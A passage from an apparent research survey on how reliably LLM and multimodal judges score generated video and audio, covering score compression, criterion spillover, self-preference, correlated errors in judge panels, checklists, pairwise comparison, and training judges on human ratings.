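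On the medical dataset, training three open models on human labels had a similarly uneven effect. It raised their average spread ratio from 0.32 to 1.08, so their scores varied about as much as people's. But the angle only fell from 87.7° to 87.1°, with overlapping margins of error. At most 3.5% of the change in the scores, measured by squared length, was in the direction of the human scores.

Training slightly improved the correlation with people, from 0.081 to 0.132, which stretching the scores could not have done alone. The angle doesn't show this improvement because it combines four criteria and measures the largest mismatch, so it can stay near 90° while some criteria improve. The dataset also pools its raters, so nobody can calculate how closely one person would have matched the same scores.

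### Score compression

Judges can seem to agree because their scores are compressed into a narrow range. Judges that give nearly every video a 4, for example, will usually match each other. In the medical dataset, the median base judge's scores had less than half the spread of the human scores.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured compression in 12 judges' marks for 977 Portuguese-language exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. These figures exaggerate the compression because human marks contain errors. The essays with the highest marks include some that were marked too high by chance, and any second marker would tend to score them lower.

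Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on English essays that two people had marked independently, grouping the essays by the first rater's mark and comparing the judges with the second rater. Compression remained in two of the four sets of essays and disappeared in a third. In the fourth, the judges spread their marks more widely than people did. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on executive decisions, found the same reversal in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Compression is therefore common but not universal, and a correction that improves scores for one kind of content may make them worse for another.

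### Spill between criteria

A judge's overall impression can also affect scores that should be separate. If the narrator of the thunder video speaks fluently, a judge might give the video a higher score for how well the thunder matches the flash. Educational researchers call this a halo effect. It is hard to measure because good work is often good in several ways, so scores for different criteria should correlate somewhat even without it.

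Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model to account for essay quality and judge severity, then checked whether the residual scores for the five criteria were still correlated. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. When six cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate request, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so part of the correlation came from scoring the criteria together.

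People's scores also spill over, perhaps more than the judges' do. On one set of English essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for the trained raters. On a second set, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters. An earlier comparison between different sets of essays had suggested that the judges' scores spilled over more, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Reducing spillover also doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate, since EduPanel's overall error was the same with a single model call.

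These measurements come from essays. Spill could be a bigger problem in video if a judge processes the picture well but barely uses the sound, because the picture might then determine both scores.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate content it generated. A high score alone does not prove self-preference, because the content may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures it by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality.

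In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) measured each judge's bias by comparing its scores with those of other judges. Twelve models that process images each wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored the captions from all 12. After putting the judges' average scores on a common scale, the researchers calculated how far each model's score for its own captions exceeded the average those captions received from all 12 models. With human-written captions as references, every model scored its own captions above that average, by between 0.49 and 3.02 standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption describing beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed ordinary wood and no beekeeper. Most of the other models gave that caption a below-average score.

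This method measures how unusual a model's scores for its own answers are, not how many points the bias adds. It would also miss a preference that all 12 judges shared. Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign of self-preference in the medical dataset, where judges scored answers from models in their own family much as other judges did.

Judges from unrelated model families probably agree with each other because they share a taste or a blind spot, rather than because of self-preference. Self-preference can make a judge disagree with people, but if each judge favours its own work, their scores should move apart. A preference for related models could produce some agreement among judges from the same family, and Koyama and colleagues found that the older model LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors.

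### What judges notice and what they reward

Two judges may disagree because they notice different things or because they value the same things differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of written responses. Each judge chose the better response in each pair and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

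Even when two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it excludes two judges with a severe position bias and any comparison whose result changed with the order of the responses. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

To find out what each judge rewarded, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight for each attribute:

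P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is 1 if response A has more of an attribute and −1 if response B does. Each w is how much that attribute matters to the judge, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose A is clearer, B is more detailed, and b is 0. With weights of 0.8 for clarity and 1.2 for detail, the total is −0.4 and A has a 40% chance of winning. Swapping the weights raises this to 60%, even though the judge still finds A clearer and B more detailed.

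The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. The judges still agreed with each other on 74.0% of overall choices but matched the reference labels on only 66.5% of the held-out pairs. The two percentages cover somewhat different pairs, and some of the reference labels came from AI models or benchmarks instead of human preferences.

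Developers can change these priorities without retraining the judge. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One benchmark with unusually predictable labels inflates this gain, which averaged 4.0 points across the other 16 datasets. New weights worked better than fine-tuning on all four judges tested with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning worked better on three of the four when all the training data was used.

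Reweighting can only use what the judge has already detected. New weights could correct a judge that gives more weight to detail in lecture videos than students do, but they could not make a judge detect late thunder if it compares the two soundtracks incorrectly.

### Why averaging does not remove shared errors

Averaging several judges is an obvious remedy for individual quirks. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of k judges is

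ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging nine judges cuts the error variance to 0.11 of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.4, the variance falls only to 0.4 + 0.6/9, or 0.47, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.4. In that case, k judges are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, which is about 2.1 for nine judges. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that every judge shares, so if they all score synchronisation one point too high, the average is also one point too high.

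*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost exactly this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, although a developer would need human labels to know in advance which member was best.

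More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate on the same kind of data, but their error correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the labels may explain part of the higher correlation. A wrong label makes every judge that answered correctly appear wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges are right 92% of the time.

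Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% versus 93.3%), because the extra independence came from weaker judges.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested averaging, using the matched reference. The last two columns show estimated results for unlimited numbers of similar judges or people, assuming the noise in an average over k of them shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

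| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One person | Unlimited judges | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° | about 47° | about 37° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° | about 64° | about 44° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | about 62° | about 43° |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would match even one person on the last two criteria. They reached limits of 66.5° and 64.6° by assuming that each extra judge adds about 60% as much as the one before. Noise in an average normally shrinks more slowly than that, so a very large panel might match one person. But it would remain far from the average of many people, because adding judges removes their individual noise but not the preference they share.

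Averaging works better against self-preference, which differs from judge to judge. Koyama and colleagues combined five models that had each favoured their own captions, by 1.05 to 3.03 standard deviations. The combination scored those models' captions between 0.90 standard deviations below average and 0.67 above. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did, with Kendall correlations of 0.564 and 0.561 respectively.

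### Panels that judge video and sound

In the best test on video with sound, LLM judges agreed with people at least as often as with each other, unlike in text. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make videos by writing code, and three judge panels scored the results. Two panels were single Gemini models that received the full video and soundtrack. The third used GPT-5.6 Sol for still frames and a Qwen model for sound. For videos made to the same brief, any two panels ranked a pair in the same order 66% to 70% of the time. Each panel matched people's choices 70% to 73% of the time.

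That comparison is inexact because the human figures leave out pairs that a panel scored equally, and one panel tied 46% of pairs. If each tie counts as half correct, the three panels matched people on about 67%, 63% and 67% of pairs, and their average matched people on 72%. Averaging helped, so some of the panels' errors were independent. The two Gemini models agreed with each other no better than with the third panel, so a shared model family had little visible effect.

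All three panels could often tell which video in a pair was better, but their scores didn't show when both were bad. When people marked both videos as bad, the panels still gave them an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as the rest.

Other studies with several judges have also found close agreement with people. In *H2R-Bench* (2026), which tests generated videos of robots imitating human actions, the average of three judges correlated with human scores at 0.79 to 0.88 on four criteria. In *CineMME* (2026), which covers written answers to questions about films and other videos, two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.81. One of the judges correlated with two experts at 0.75 and 0.66, and the experts correlated with each other at 0.75. These figures give a c of about 0.91, higher than any in the Indian-language study, though the judge was scoring text.

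Agreement on rankings is less informative because it can hide disagreement about single videos. In *MSBench* (2026), two judges ranked 14 video generators almost identically (0.996), but their scores for single videos differed more, especially on whether the motion was physically plausible. Judges can also have the same kind of bias without agreeing. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) reports that when four smaller judges compared pairs of clips in both orders, they chose the clip in the same position both times in 69% to 99% of pairs. Swapping the order reveals this position bias, but it doesn't reveal a shared preference for certain kinds of clips.

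None of these studies gives all three correlations for synchronisation or engagement, where a shared error would matter most. Synchronisation is the greater concern, because several models that called nearly every soundtrack synchronised, as Qwen3-Omni did, would agree almost perfectly while missing the same errors, such as late thunder.

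## Changing what the judge is asked and shown

Researchers can improve a judge without retraining it, either by asking a clearer question or by supplying better evidence. A clearer question helps when the judge and human raters interpret a criterion or use the scale differently. Better evidence helps when the judge has missed something, such as the moment a sound starts. Most of the measured gains come from text, silent video or speech, so the case for using these methods to judge synchronisation and engagement is partly an inference.

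### Scale points and examples

Anchors are written descriptions of what each point on a scale means. They help only if they describe something a rater can recognise. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), a prompt for rating chatbot replies on engagement describes a 1 as "generic and dull" and a 3 as "very interesting". These descriptions mostly restate the question, so two raters with different tastes would still disagree.

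Using fewer scale points can also help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research agents, reduced the verdicts available for each criterion from three to two. Agreement with people, measured by an accuracy score that counts each verdict equally, rose from about 0.54 to 0.73. Part of that rise occurs because a random guess is right more often with two options than three. Rescaling the figures so that guessing scores 0 gives a smaller rise, from about 0.31 to 0.46.

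Another option is to add human-scored examples to the judge's prompt. *ReVAgent* (2026) does this for teaching videos, using ratings of 70 videos by 45 people. It used 38 videos to write the prompt, 12 to adjust it, and the last 20 for testing. The test videos covered different families of problems from the other 50, because otherwise the judge might do well just by recognising a problem from its examples.

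*Video-Bench* (2025) uses the term "few-shot scoring" for a different method, which needs no human scores. When GPT-4o rated silent videos one at a time, it often gave them all the same middling score, an extreme case of score compression. *Video-Bench* therefore gives the judge a batch of videos generated from the same prompt. As the judge scores each one, it can see the rest of the batch and the scores it has already given.

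The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings before and after adding either this method or a second one, the chain of queries. The last two columns show Krippendorff's alpha between the complete judge and human raters, and among the human raters themselves.

| Criterion | Method added | Correlation before | Correlation after | Judge and people | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Batch | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
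| Aesthetic quality | Batch | 0.627 | 0.702 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Temporal consistency | Batch | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Motion | Batch | 0.452 | 0.514 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Overall match with prompt | Queries | 0.671 | 0.732 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Objects | Queries | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Colour | Queries | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Action | Queries | 0.662 | 0.718 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Scene | Queries | 0.675 | 0.733 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

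Batching barely helped with temporal consistency, or whether objects and colours stay stable from frame to frame. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the paper's main results give the complete judge a correlation of only 0.402 there. The judge fell clearly short of people only on temporal consistency and motion, which both depend on what happens between frames. The other videos in a batch can show the judge what good quality looks like, but it still sees no more of the video it is scoring.

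Batching also makes each score depend on the other videos in the batch. A mediocre video might get a 4 among poor ones and a 2 among excellent ones. The method is therefore better suited to comparing generators than to deciding whether a single video is good enough to publish.

These gains may not carry over to another judge model. In a smaller test with 30 prompts per criterion, three versions of GPT-4o had correlations of 0.427, 0.469 and 0.309 on motion. The difference between versions was larger than the gain from batching.

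### A chain of queries

A judge asked directly whether a video matches its prompt may let the prompt suggest the answer. The chain of queries in *Video-Bench* makes the judge look for details first:

1. The judge describes the video.
2. A text-only model reads the description and the prompt, and writes questions about the criterion. For a video of a koala among waves, one question is whether the koala's brown was ever confused with the colour of the waves.
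3. The judge returns to the video, describes it again and answers the questions.
4. The judge gives a score based on the video, the answers and the written guidelines.

The chain raised correlations by 0.045 to 0.061 on all five criteria. These are modest gains, but they brought the judge level with people.

The method would be riskier for sound, because it relies on the judge's own descriptions. Wen and colleagues found that models described sounds in silent clips. If a judge writes that thunder follows the flash in a muted video, it may answer every later question as though the thunder were there.

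### Five checks for sound, and the trouble with "engaging"

Another way to clarify a broad criterion is to split it into yes-or-no checks. For the thunder video, "the audio fits the video" could become five:

| Check | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Is there thunder on the soundtrack? | Sound alone |
| Does the thunder start after its flash? | Exact times of flash and thunder |
| Is the gap about three seconds for the strike a kilometre away? | Narration and exact times |
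| Do the presenter's lips move in time with the words? | Closely spaced frames and sound |
| Does every other sound belong in the scene? | Sound and a few frames |

If the thunder comes before its flash, the video fails the second and third checks, and a simple count gives it 60%.

With equal weights, a serious fault may lower the score too little. *VideoArgus* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each essential criterion a cap. If a video fails an essential criterion and the cap is below its weighted average, its final score is halfway between the two. A video with an average of 8 out of 10 and a cap of 4 would get a 6.

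The five checks cover most of what people mean by the sound fitting the picture, but not whether background music suits the mood. They also do not improve the judge's perception, so a model that labels nearly every soundtrack synchronised will probably answer yes to the second and fourth checks as well.

"The video is engaging" is much harder to split into separate checks. A judge could check whether the video opens with a question, uses a familiar example and changes the picture often, but a dull video could pass all three. Asking "Is it interesting?" is closer to what "engaging" means, but the answer still depends on the viewer.

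Chatbot researchers had the same difficulty. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019) asked annotators whether a reply was interesting, yes or no, and used the answers as a stand-in for engagement. *EnDex* (2022) gave raters a list of signs of engagement, including good questions and funny or creative language, but people also disagree about what is funny. The survey *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) left engagingness out of its recommended criteria because a rater cannot judge it from a single response. A full video gives a rater more evidence than a single response, and a profile of the intended student specifies the viewer, but neither shows how that viewer will react.

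Some evaluations therefore use checks only for the qualities they suit. *T2AV-Compass* (2025), which tests models that generate video with sound, uses a checklist to assess whether a clip follows instructions but has the judge score realism directly.

### Whether checklists bring judges closer to people

The evidence that checklists improve judges' agreement with people is mixed. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) split criteria for rating text into yes-or-no questions and tested 12 judge models. The judges' average correlation with people rose by 0.10, while agreement between the judges rose by 0.45.

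In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) ran each judgment ten times and added a checklist only where the judge had been inconsistent. They tested six kinds of checklist with eight models. In pairwise comparison, they found statistically significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations, and selective use often improved accuracy. They found no significant differences in direct scoring, but the human ratings for that task were noisy, with correlations between raters of 0.353 and 0.519 on the two halves of the dataset, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

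A bad checklist can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Individual questions can also mislead. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), average agreement between a human and several models ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others. Agreement of 10% suggests the models interpreted the question differently from the human, and the study used such results to decide which questions to revise.

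Finer checklists may raise agreement by replacing the quality being judged with something easier to check, such as the number of hooks in a video. On the unsolved biomedical questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), using a fixed checklist instead of general quality scores raised the correlation between LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* leaves the comparison with human experts for later, so it doesn't show whether the checklist also brought the judges closer to expert ratings.

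That comparison could test the objection. If the checklist made the judges less noisy without changing what they measured, their correlation with people should rise by a factor of √(0.82/0.35), or about 1.5. A smaller rise would suggest that the judges had started to agree on something that matters less to people. This may have happened in *CheckEval*, where agreement between judges rose much more than correlation with people. But the two increases use different measures, and checks can make judges equally strict, which improves agreement without affecting correlation.

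The objection is weak for synchronisation, because whether thunder starts after its flash is part of synchronisation itself. It is much stronger for engagement, where people may accept every check and still disagree about the total score. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare responses in 23 selected cases. They agreed on 92.3% of single-attribute comparisons, such as which response was clearer, but on only 62.1% of overall preferences. A checklist with fixed weights hides that disagreement because it applies one set of priorities to everybody.

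One reply is to base the weights of the checks on people's overall judgments. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), an LLM answers the checks, and a separate model fitted to human judgments turns the answers into a score. If opening questions do not predict engagement, the check for them should get little weight. This only partly answers the objection, because no weighting can recover a quality that none of the checks captures.

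Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checks that correlated poorly with human scores closely resembled checks that people had written themselves. The low correlation may therefore be partly due to human raters applying their own criteria inconsistently.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored the empathy of AI conversations with a nine-part rubric. These scores had a correlation of 0.748 with overall scores from four other models that did not see the rubric. This suggests that the rubric measures more than one model's preferences, but comparisons between models cannot show whether people would agree with it.

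Judges given checks can still disagree, even with each other. When Diao and colleagues compared their judge panels' answers to checks on generated videos, raw agreement was 91% to 95%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.42 to 0.54.

### Comparing two clips instead of scoring one

Pairwise comparison removes the need to define what a score of 3 means. It may also produce better human ratings, since *Beyond Time Shifts* argues that people find it easier to say which of two flawed soundtracks fits a video better than to score one alone.

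*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of direct comparison for speech. GPT-4o-Audio, a model that accepts audio input, rated the quality of clips in three datasets from 1 to 5. The researchers used these scores to predict which clip in each pair people had rated higher, counting a tie as half correct. Accuracy was 52.8%, 46.5% and 51.5%, about the same as guessing. When the model compared the two clips directly, accuracy rose to 70.5%, 70.5% and 65.5%.

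*AudioJudge* also tests how to present the clips. The usual method sends each clip as a separate file. The alternative joins the two clips into one recording, with a signal between them. It can also add solved examples, joined into a second recording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Presentation | Same pronunciation | Faster speech | Same speaker | English naturalness | Mandarin quality | Thai pronunciation |
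|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no examples | 46.0 | 46.9 | 61.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Separate, four examples | 46.5 | 53.6 | 59.5 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Joined, no examples | 66.0 | 54.2 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Joined, four examples | 66.5 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| People | 69.5 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 |

Most of the improvement came from joining the clips. With separate clips, average accuracy was 60.2% with or without solved examples. Joining the clips raised it to 65.4%, and adding examples to the joined clips raised it to 66.9%. Solved examples alone are therefore not a dependable remedy. The human figures come from two new annotators, whom the researchers scored against the same labels as the model, so the comparison is fair.

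The judge came close to human raters on pronunciation and English naturalness but remained far behind on speaking rate, which matters for judging the pace of a lesson. When the two recordings were given as separate clips, it named the second as faster in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. For English naturalness, this position bias grew as the difference in quality shrank, so pairwise comparison is least reliable when recordings are similar in quality, which is when a developer most needs it. The judge also tended to prefer the longer answer when people had rated two answers equally.

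Manakul and colleagues also split the judge into three, for the words, the delivery and the sound quality. They told each judge to ignore the other two aspects and chose the winner by majority vote. They used this panel to rank 13 voice systems, with 508 human comparisons as the reference. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.731 to 0.802 for GPT-4o-Audio and from 0.846 to 0.912 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only 13 systems, changes of this size could come from a few systems changing rank. Adding joined examples raised the GPT panel's correlation to 0.846 but lowered the Gemini panel's to 0.857.

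### More frames, and separate passes for sound and picture

Liang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising the frame rate of a whole clip to five frames per second. A judge could instead sample densely only around key events. The two-minute thunder video has 3,000 frames at 25 frames per second. Sampling two frames per second throughout, plus every frame in a one-second window around each of five events, would take about 365.

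Zeng and colleagues use a version of this idea in *VideoArgus*, which judges silent video. Before seeing any output, a language model writes a rubric for each request, averaging about 12 criteria, and plans what evidence each criterion needs. The judge normally gets up to 24 frames at four a second, but can examine up to 48 at eight a second for questions about timing. It can also use tools that track objects, read text on screen or detect flicker.

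To test the judge, 15 people scored 1,260 videos, six for each of 210 requests. A second version of the judge replaced the specialised tools with ordinary questions to the judge model. For videos made to the same request, the Spearman correlation with people's scores, averaged across five kinds of video generation and editing, was 0.62 with the tools and 0.59 without them. The difference was largest for videos generated from text alone, at 0.496 with the tools and 0.436 without them. Both versions used the same sampled frames, so the test does not show whether denser sampling helped.

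Finding the right moment in a video is a separate problem from seeing it clearly. *WorldCast* (2026) uses an AI agent to choose key frames for a judge. On 100 videos, the judge's scores for those frames correlated at 0.95 with its scores for frames that people had chosen. The agent was therefore a good substitute for people at choosing frames, but the correlation does not show that the scores were right. In long videos, the search can fail. *PlaylistEval* (2026) gave a Gemini model the relevant segments, each 10 to 30 minutes long. Letting the model fetch its own evidence raised its accuracy from 63.9% to only 65.9%, compared with 93.0% for people.

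More frames may not help if the picture leads the judge to imagine a sound. Having the judge list the sounds and their times in a separate pass, before it sees any video, could prevent this. Selvakumar and colleagues' blocking experiment supports the idea, because the model described mismatched sound better when it could not use the picture in its last layers. But Diao and colleagues' panel of separate models for frames and sound had no clear advantage over their Gemini panels, although this is a weak test because the panels used different models.

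### Specialist detectors

A judge can also work from measurements made by other software. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates generated videos with sound by passing detectors' readings to Gemini 3 Flash. For example, to check whether a musician plays a C major scale, one program converts the sound into a list of notes and Gemini compares the list with the request, so it works with note names instead of having to recognise pitch from the audio.

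Ten experts rated results for 85 tasks. They gave absolute scores for on-screen text and pitch, and compared pairs for the other qualities.

| Quality | Specialist software | Correlation with experts | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen text | Text recognition | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Musical pitch | Note transcription | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Consistent faces | Face recognition | 0.83 | 0.85 |
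| Speech content | Speech recognition | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Physical plausibility | Motion scoring | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Match with the whole prompt | None | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low correlation for pitch to the generators, which played the wrong notes so often that human scores clustered near the bottom of the scale. Disagreement between experts probably explains little of it. If the reference was the average of all ten experts' scores, a judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.91, even with a kappa of 0.32 between experts.

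The high correlations don't show how much the detectors contributed, because the study didn't test Gemini without them. Gemini did as well on overall prompt match, which it judged without a detector, as on faces and speech. The experts did not rate timing, and the benchmark reports timing estimates from Synchformer and a lip-sync model without passing them to Gemini.

Evidence from other judges suggests that extra information does not always help. In Xu and colleagues' StudioBench, a detector flagged suspicious mouth movements for the judge to check, but the judge still agreed poorly with people on lip sync. Manakul and colleagues gave their judge accurate transcripts along with separate speech clips. Its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 63.0% on pronunciation but fell on the other five tasks, including from 61.5% to 51.8% on recognising whether two clips had the same speaker. A transcript can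 help a judge work out how a word should sound, but it contains no information about the speaker's voice.

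## Training, calibrating and correcting judges with human ratings

Developers can use human ratings to train a judge, to convert its scores to the human scale, or to correct its averages. Only training can teach a judge to detect faults it was missing. Training has made small models agree with people better than much larger models do, but most of the tests used clips from the same generators as the training data. Rescaling and correction take fewer resources, but they depend on what the judge can already detect.

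### Learning from ranked soundtracks

Human comparisons show which of two soundtracks fits a video better, but a developer with a single clip needs a score. *Beyond Time Shifts* turns comparisons into scores in four steps:

1. Ten models each generate a soundtrack for the same silent five-second video. The dataset, SynthSync, covers 2,267 real videos.
2. Three groups of annotators compare all 45 possible pairs of soundtracks for each video, about 306,000 comparisons in total. The soundtracks are then ranked by how many comparisons they won.
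3. The researchers take a small omni-modal model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and replace the part that writes words with a small network that outputs one number. They train it on the ranked pairs.
4. They train it further on whole lists of soundtracks, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The third step treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which soundtrack people will prefer:

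P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If people preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Training starts with pairs of soundtracks far apart in the ranking, such as first and ninth, and moves on to closer pairs.

A model trained on separate pairs may still rank the whole list poorly. In the fourth step, the model scores six soundtracks for one video, and adding random noise to the scores produces 12 slightly different rankings. Each ranking receives a reward for matching the human ranking, based on measures such as Kendall's τ and whether the best soundtrack came first. Training then moves the model towards the rankings with above-average rewards.

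The table shows results on 500 videos held out from training. DeSync, which is based on Synchformer, and JavisScore are both automatic measures of synchronisation.

| Judge or measure | Pairs ordered as people ordered them | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, untrained | 51.0% | −0.01 |
| DeSync | 61.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 0.35 |
| JavisScore | 69.4% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, trained on pairs | 71.1% | 0.45 |
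| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, trained on pairs and lists | 72.4% | 0.49 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the pairs, but it also depended on how the model output its score. The model ordered only about 56% of pairs correctly when trained to write the score as text, and 59% when trained to predict each soundtrack's rank as a number. A prompted judge's poor scores for timing may therefore be partly due to difficulty converting what it detects into a written number. This is consistent with the large gains Guan and colleagues got by training Qwen3-Omni on human ratings.

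The study doesn't report how often the three groups of annotators agreed, so 72.4% could be close to the rate of human agreement or well below it. The researchers trained and tested the model only on comparisons between soundtracks for the same video, so adding 5 points to every score for one video would change neither the training objective nor the results. They argue that a single model applied to every video will develop a common scale, but they don't test whether a 2 for a barking dog means the same as a 2 for a drummer.

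### Learning from damaged clips

Ranking soundtracks takes a lot of human work, but researchers can create some faults with software. In *AVBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made mismatched versions of 30,000 real clips, mostly of people, so they knew the right answer without human ratings. They trained three judges on 100,000 examples each. One compares sound with picture, another sound with a caption, and the third picture with a caption.

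For the judge of sound and picture, they damaged the soundtrack by shifting it by 0.2 to 3 seconds, changing its speed or pitch, adding noise, or replacing it with sound from another scene. For the other two judges, a language model rewrote the captions. It changed "woman" to "boy" in one example, and a trembling, hesitant voice to a calm, steady one in another. The judges therefore learned about emotion by comparing clips with captions, which may not teach them whether a cheerful voice suits a sad face.

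Each judge answers a yes-or-no question, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the clip scores 0.75. This score is much more fine-grained than a one-word answer, but 0.75 does not mean that 75% of viewers would say yes.

On test examples with inserted errors, the judge of sound and picture was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% for ImageBind. The judges that used captions reached 91.4% for picture and 84.4% for sound. Untrained models did badly because they usually answered yes.

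Those results show that the judges can detect the kinds of errors they were trained on. To test whether they also agree with people on generated clips, Yang and colleagues had four experts compare videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 Fast, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6. The trained judge of picture and caption chose the same video as the experts 92.3% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the untrained model. At system level, the two caption judges' results correlated with the experts' preferences at 0.95 and 0.97. However, with only four generators, unrelated scores would correlate at 0.95 or higher about one time in 40.

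The trained judge of sound and picture surprisingly gave all five generators tested higher scores on difficult prompts, many of which involve several speakers, overlapping speech or crowd noise. A separate lip-sync measure gave all five lower scores on these prompts. Seedance 1.5 Pro's score from the judge rose from 0.65 to 0.74, while its lip-sync score fell from 5.0 to 3.3. The judge may miss faults in crowded scenes, or the lip-sync measure may work badly when several faces are on screen. Comparing both with human ratings of the difficult clips alone would help to show which is right.

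### A small trained judge against large general ones

Using a larger model is an alternative to training. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The test covers physical interactions, which general judges often get wrong, but not sound or engagement. People scored 800 videos from 1 to 5 for physical adherence (whether movements and objects obey physics) and instruction alignment (whether the video shows the requested task).

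The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 12,000 other videos. They first trained it on human-checked scores and explanations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only when its score exactly matched the human score. The table shows Pearson correlations and mean squared error, both measured against human scores.

| Judge | Physical adherence | Instruction alignment | Both combined | Mean squared error |
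|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.379 | 0.461 | 0.401 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on scores | 0.624 | 0.766 | 0.700 | 0.79 |
| RoboJudge-9B, with reinforcement learning | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.719 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 0.618 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 0.655 | 0.587 | 1.38 |

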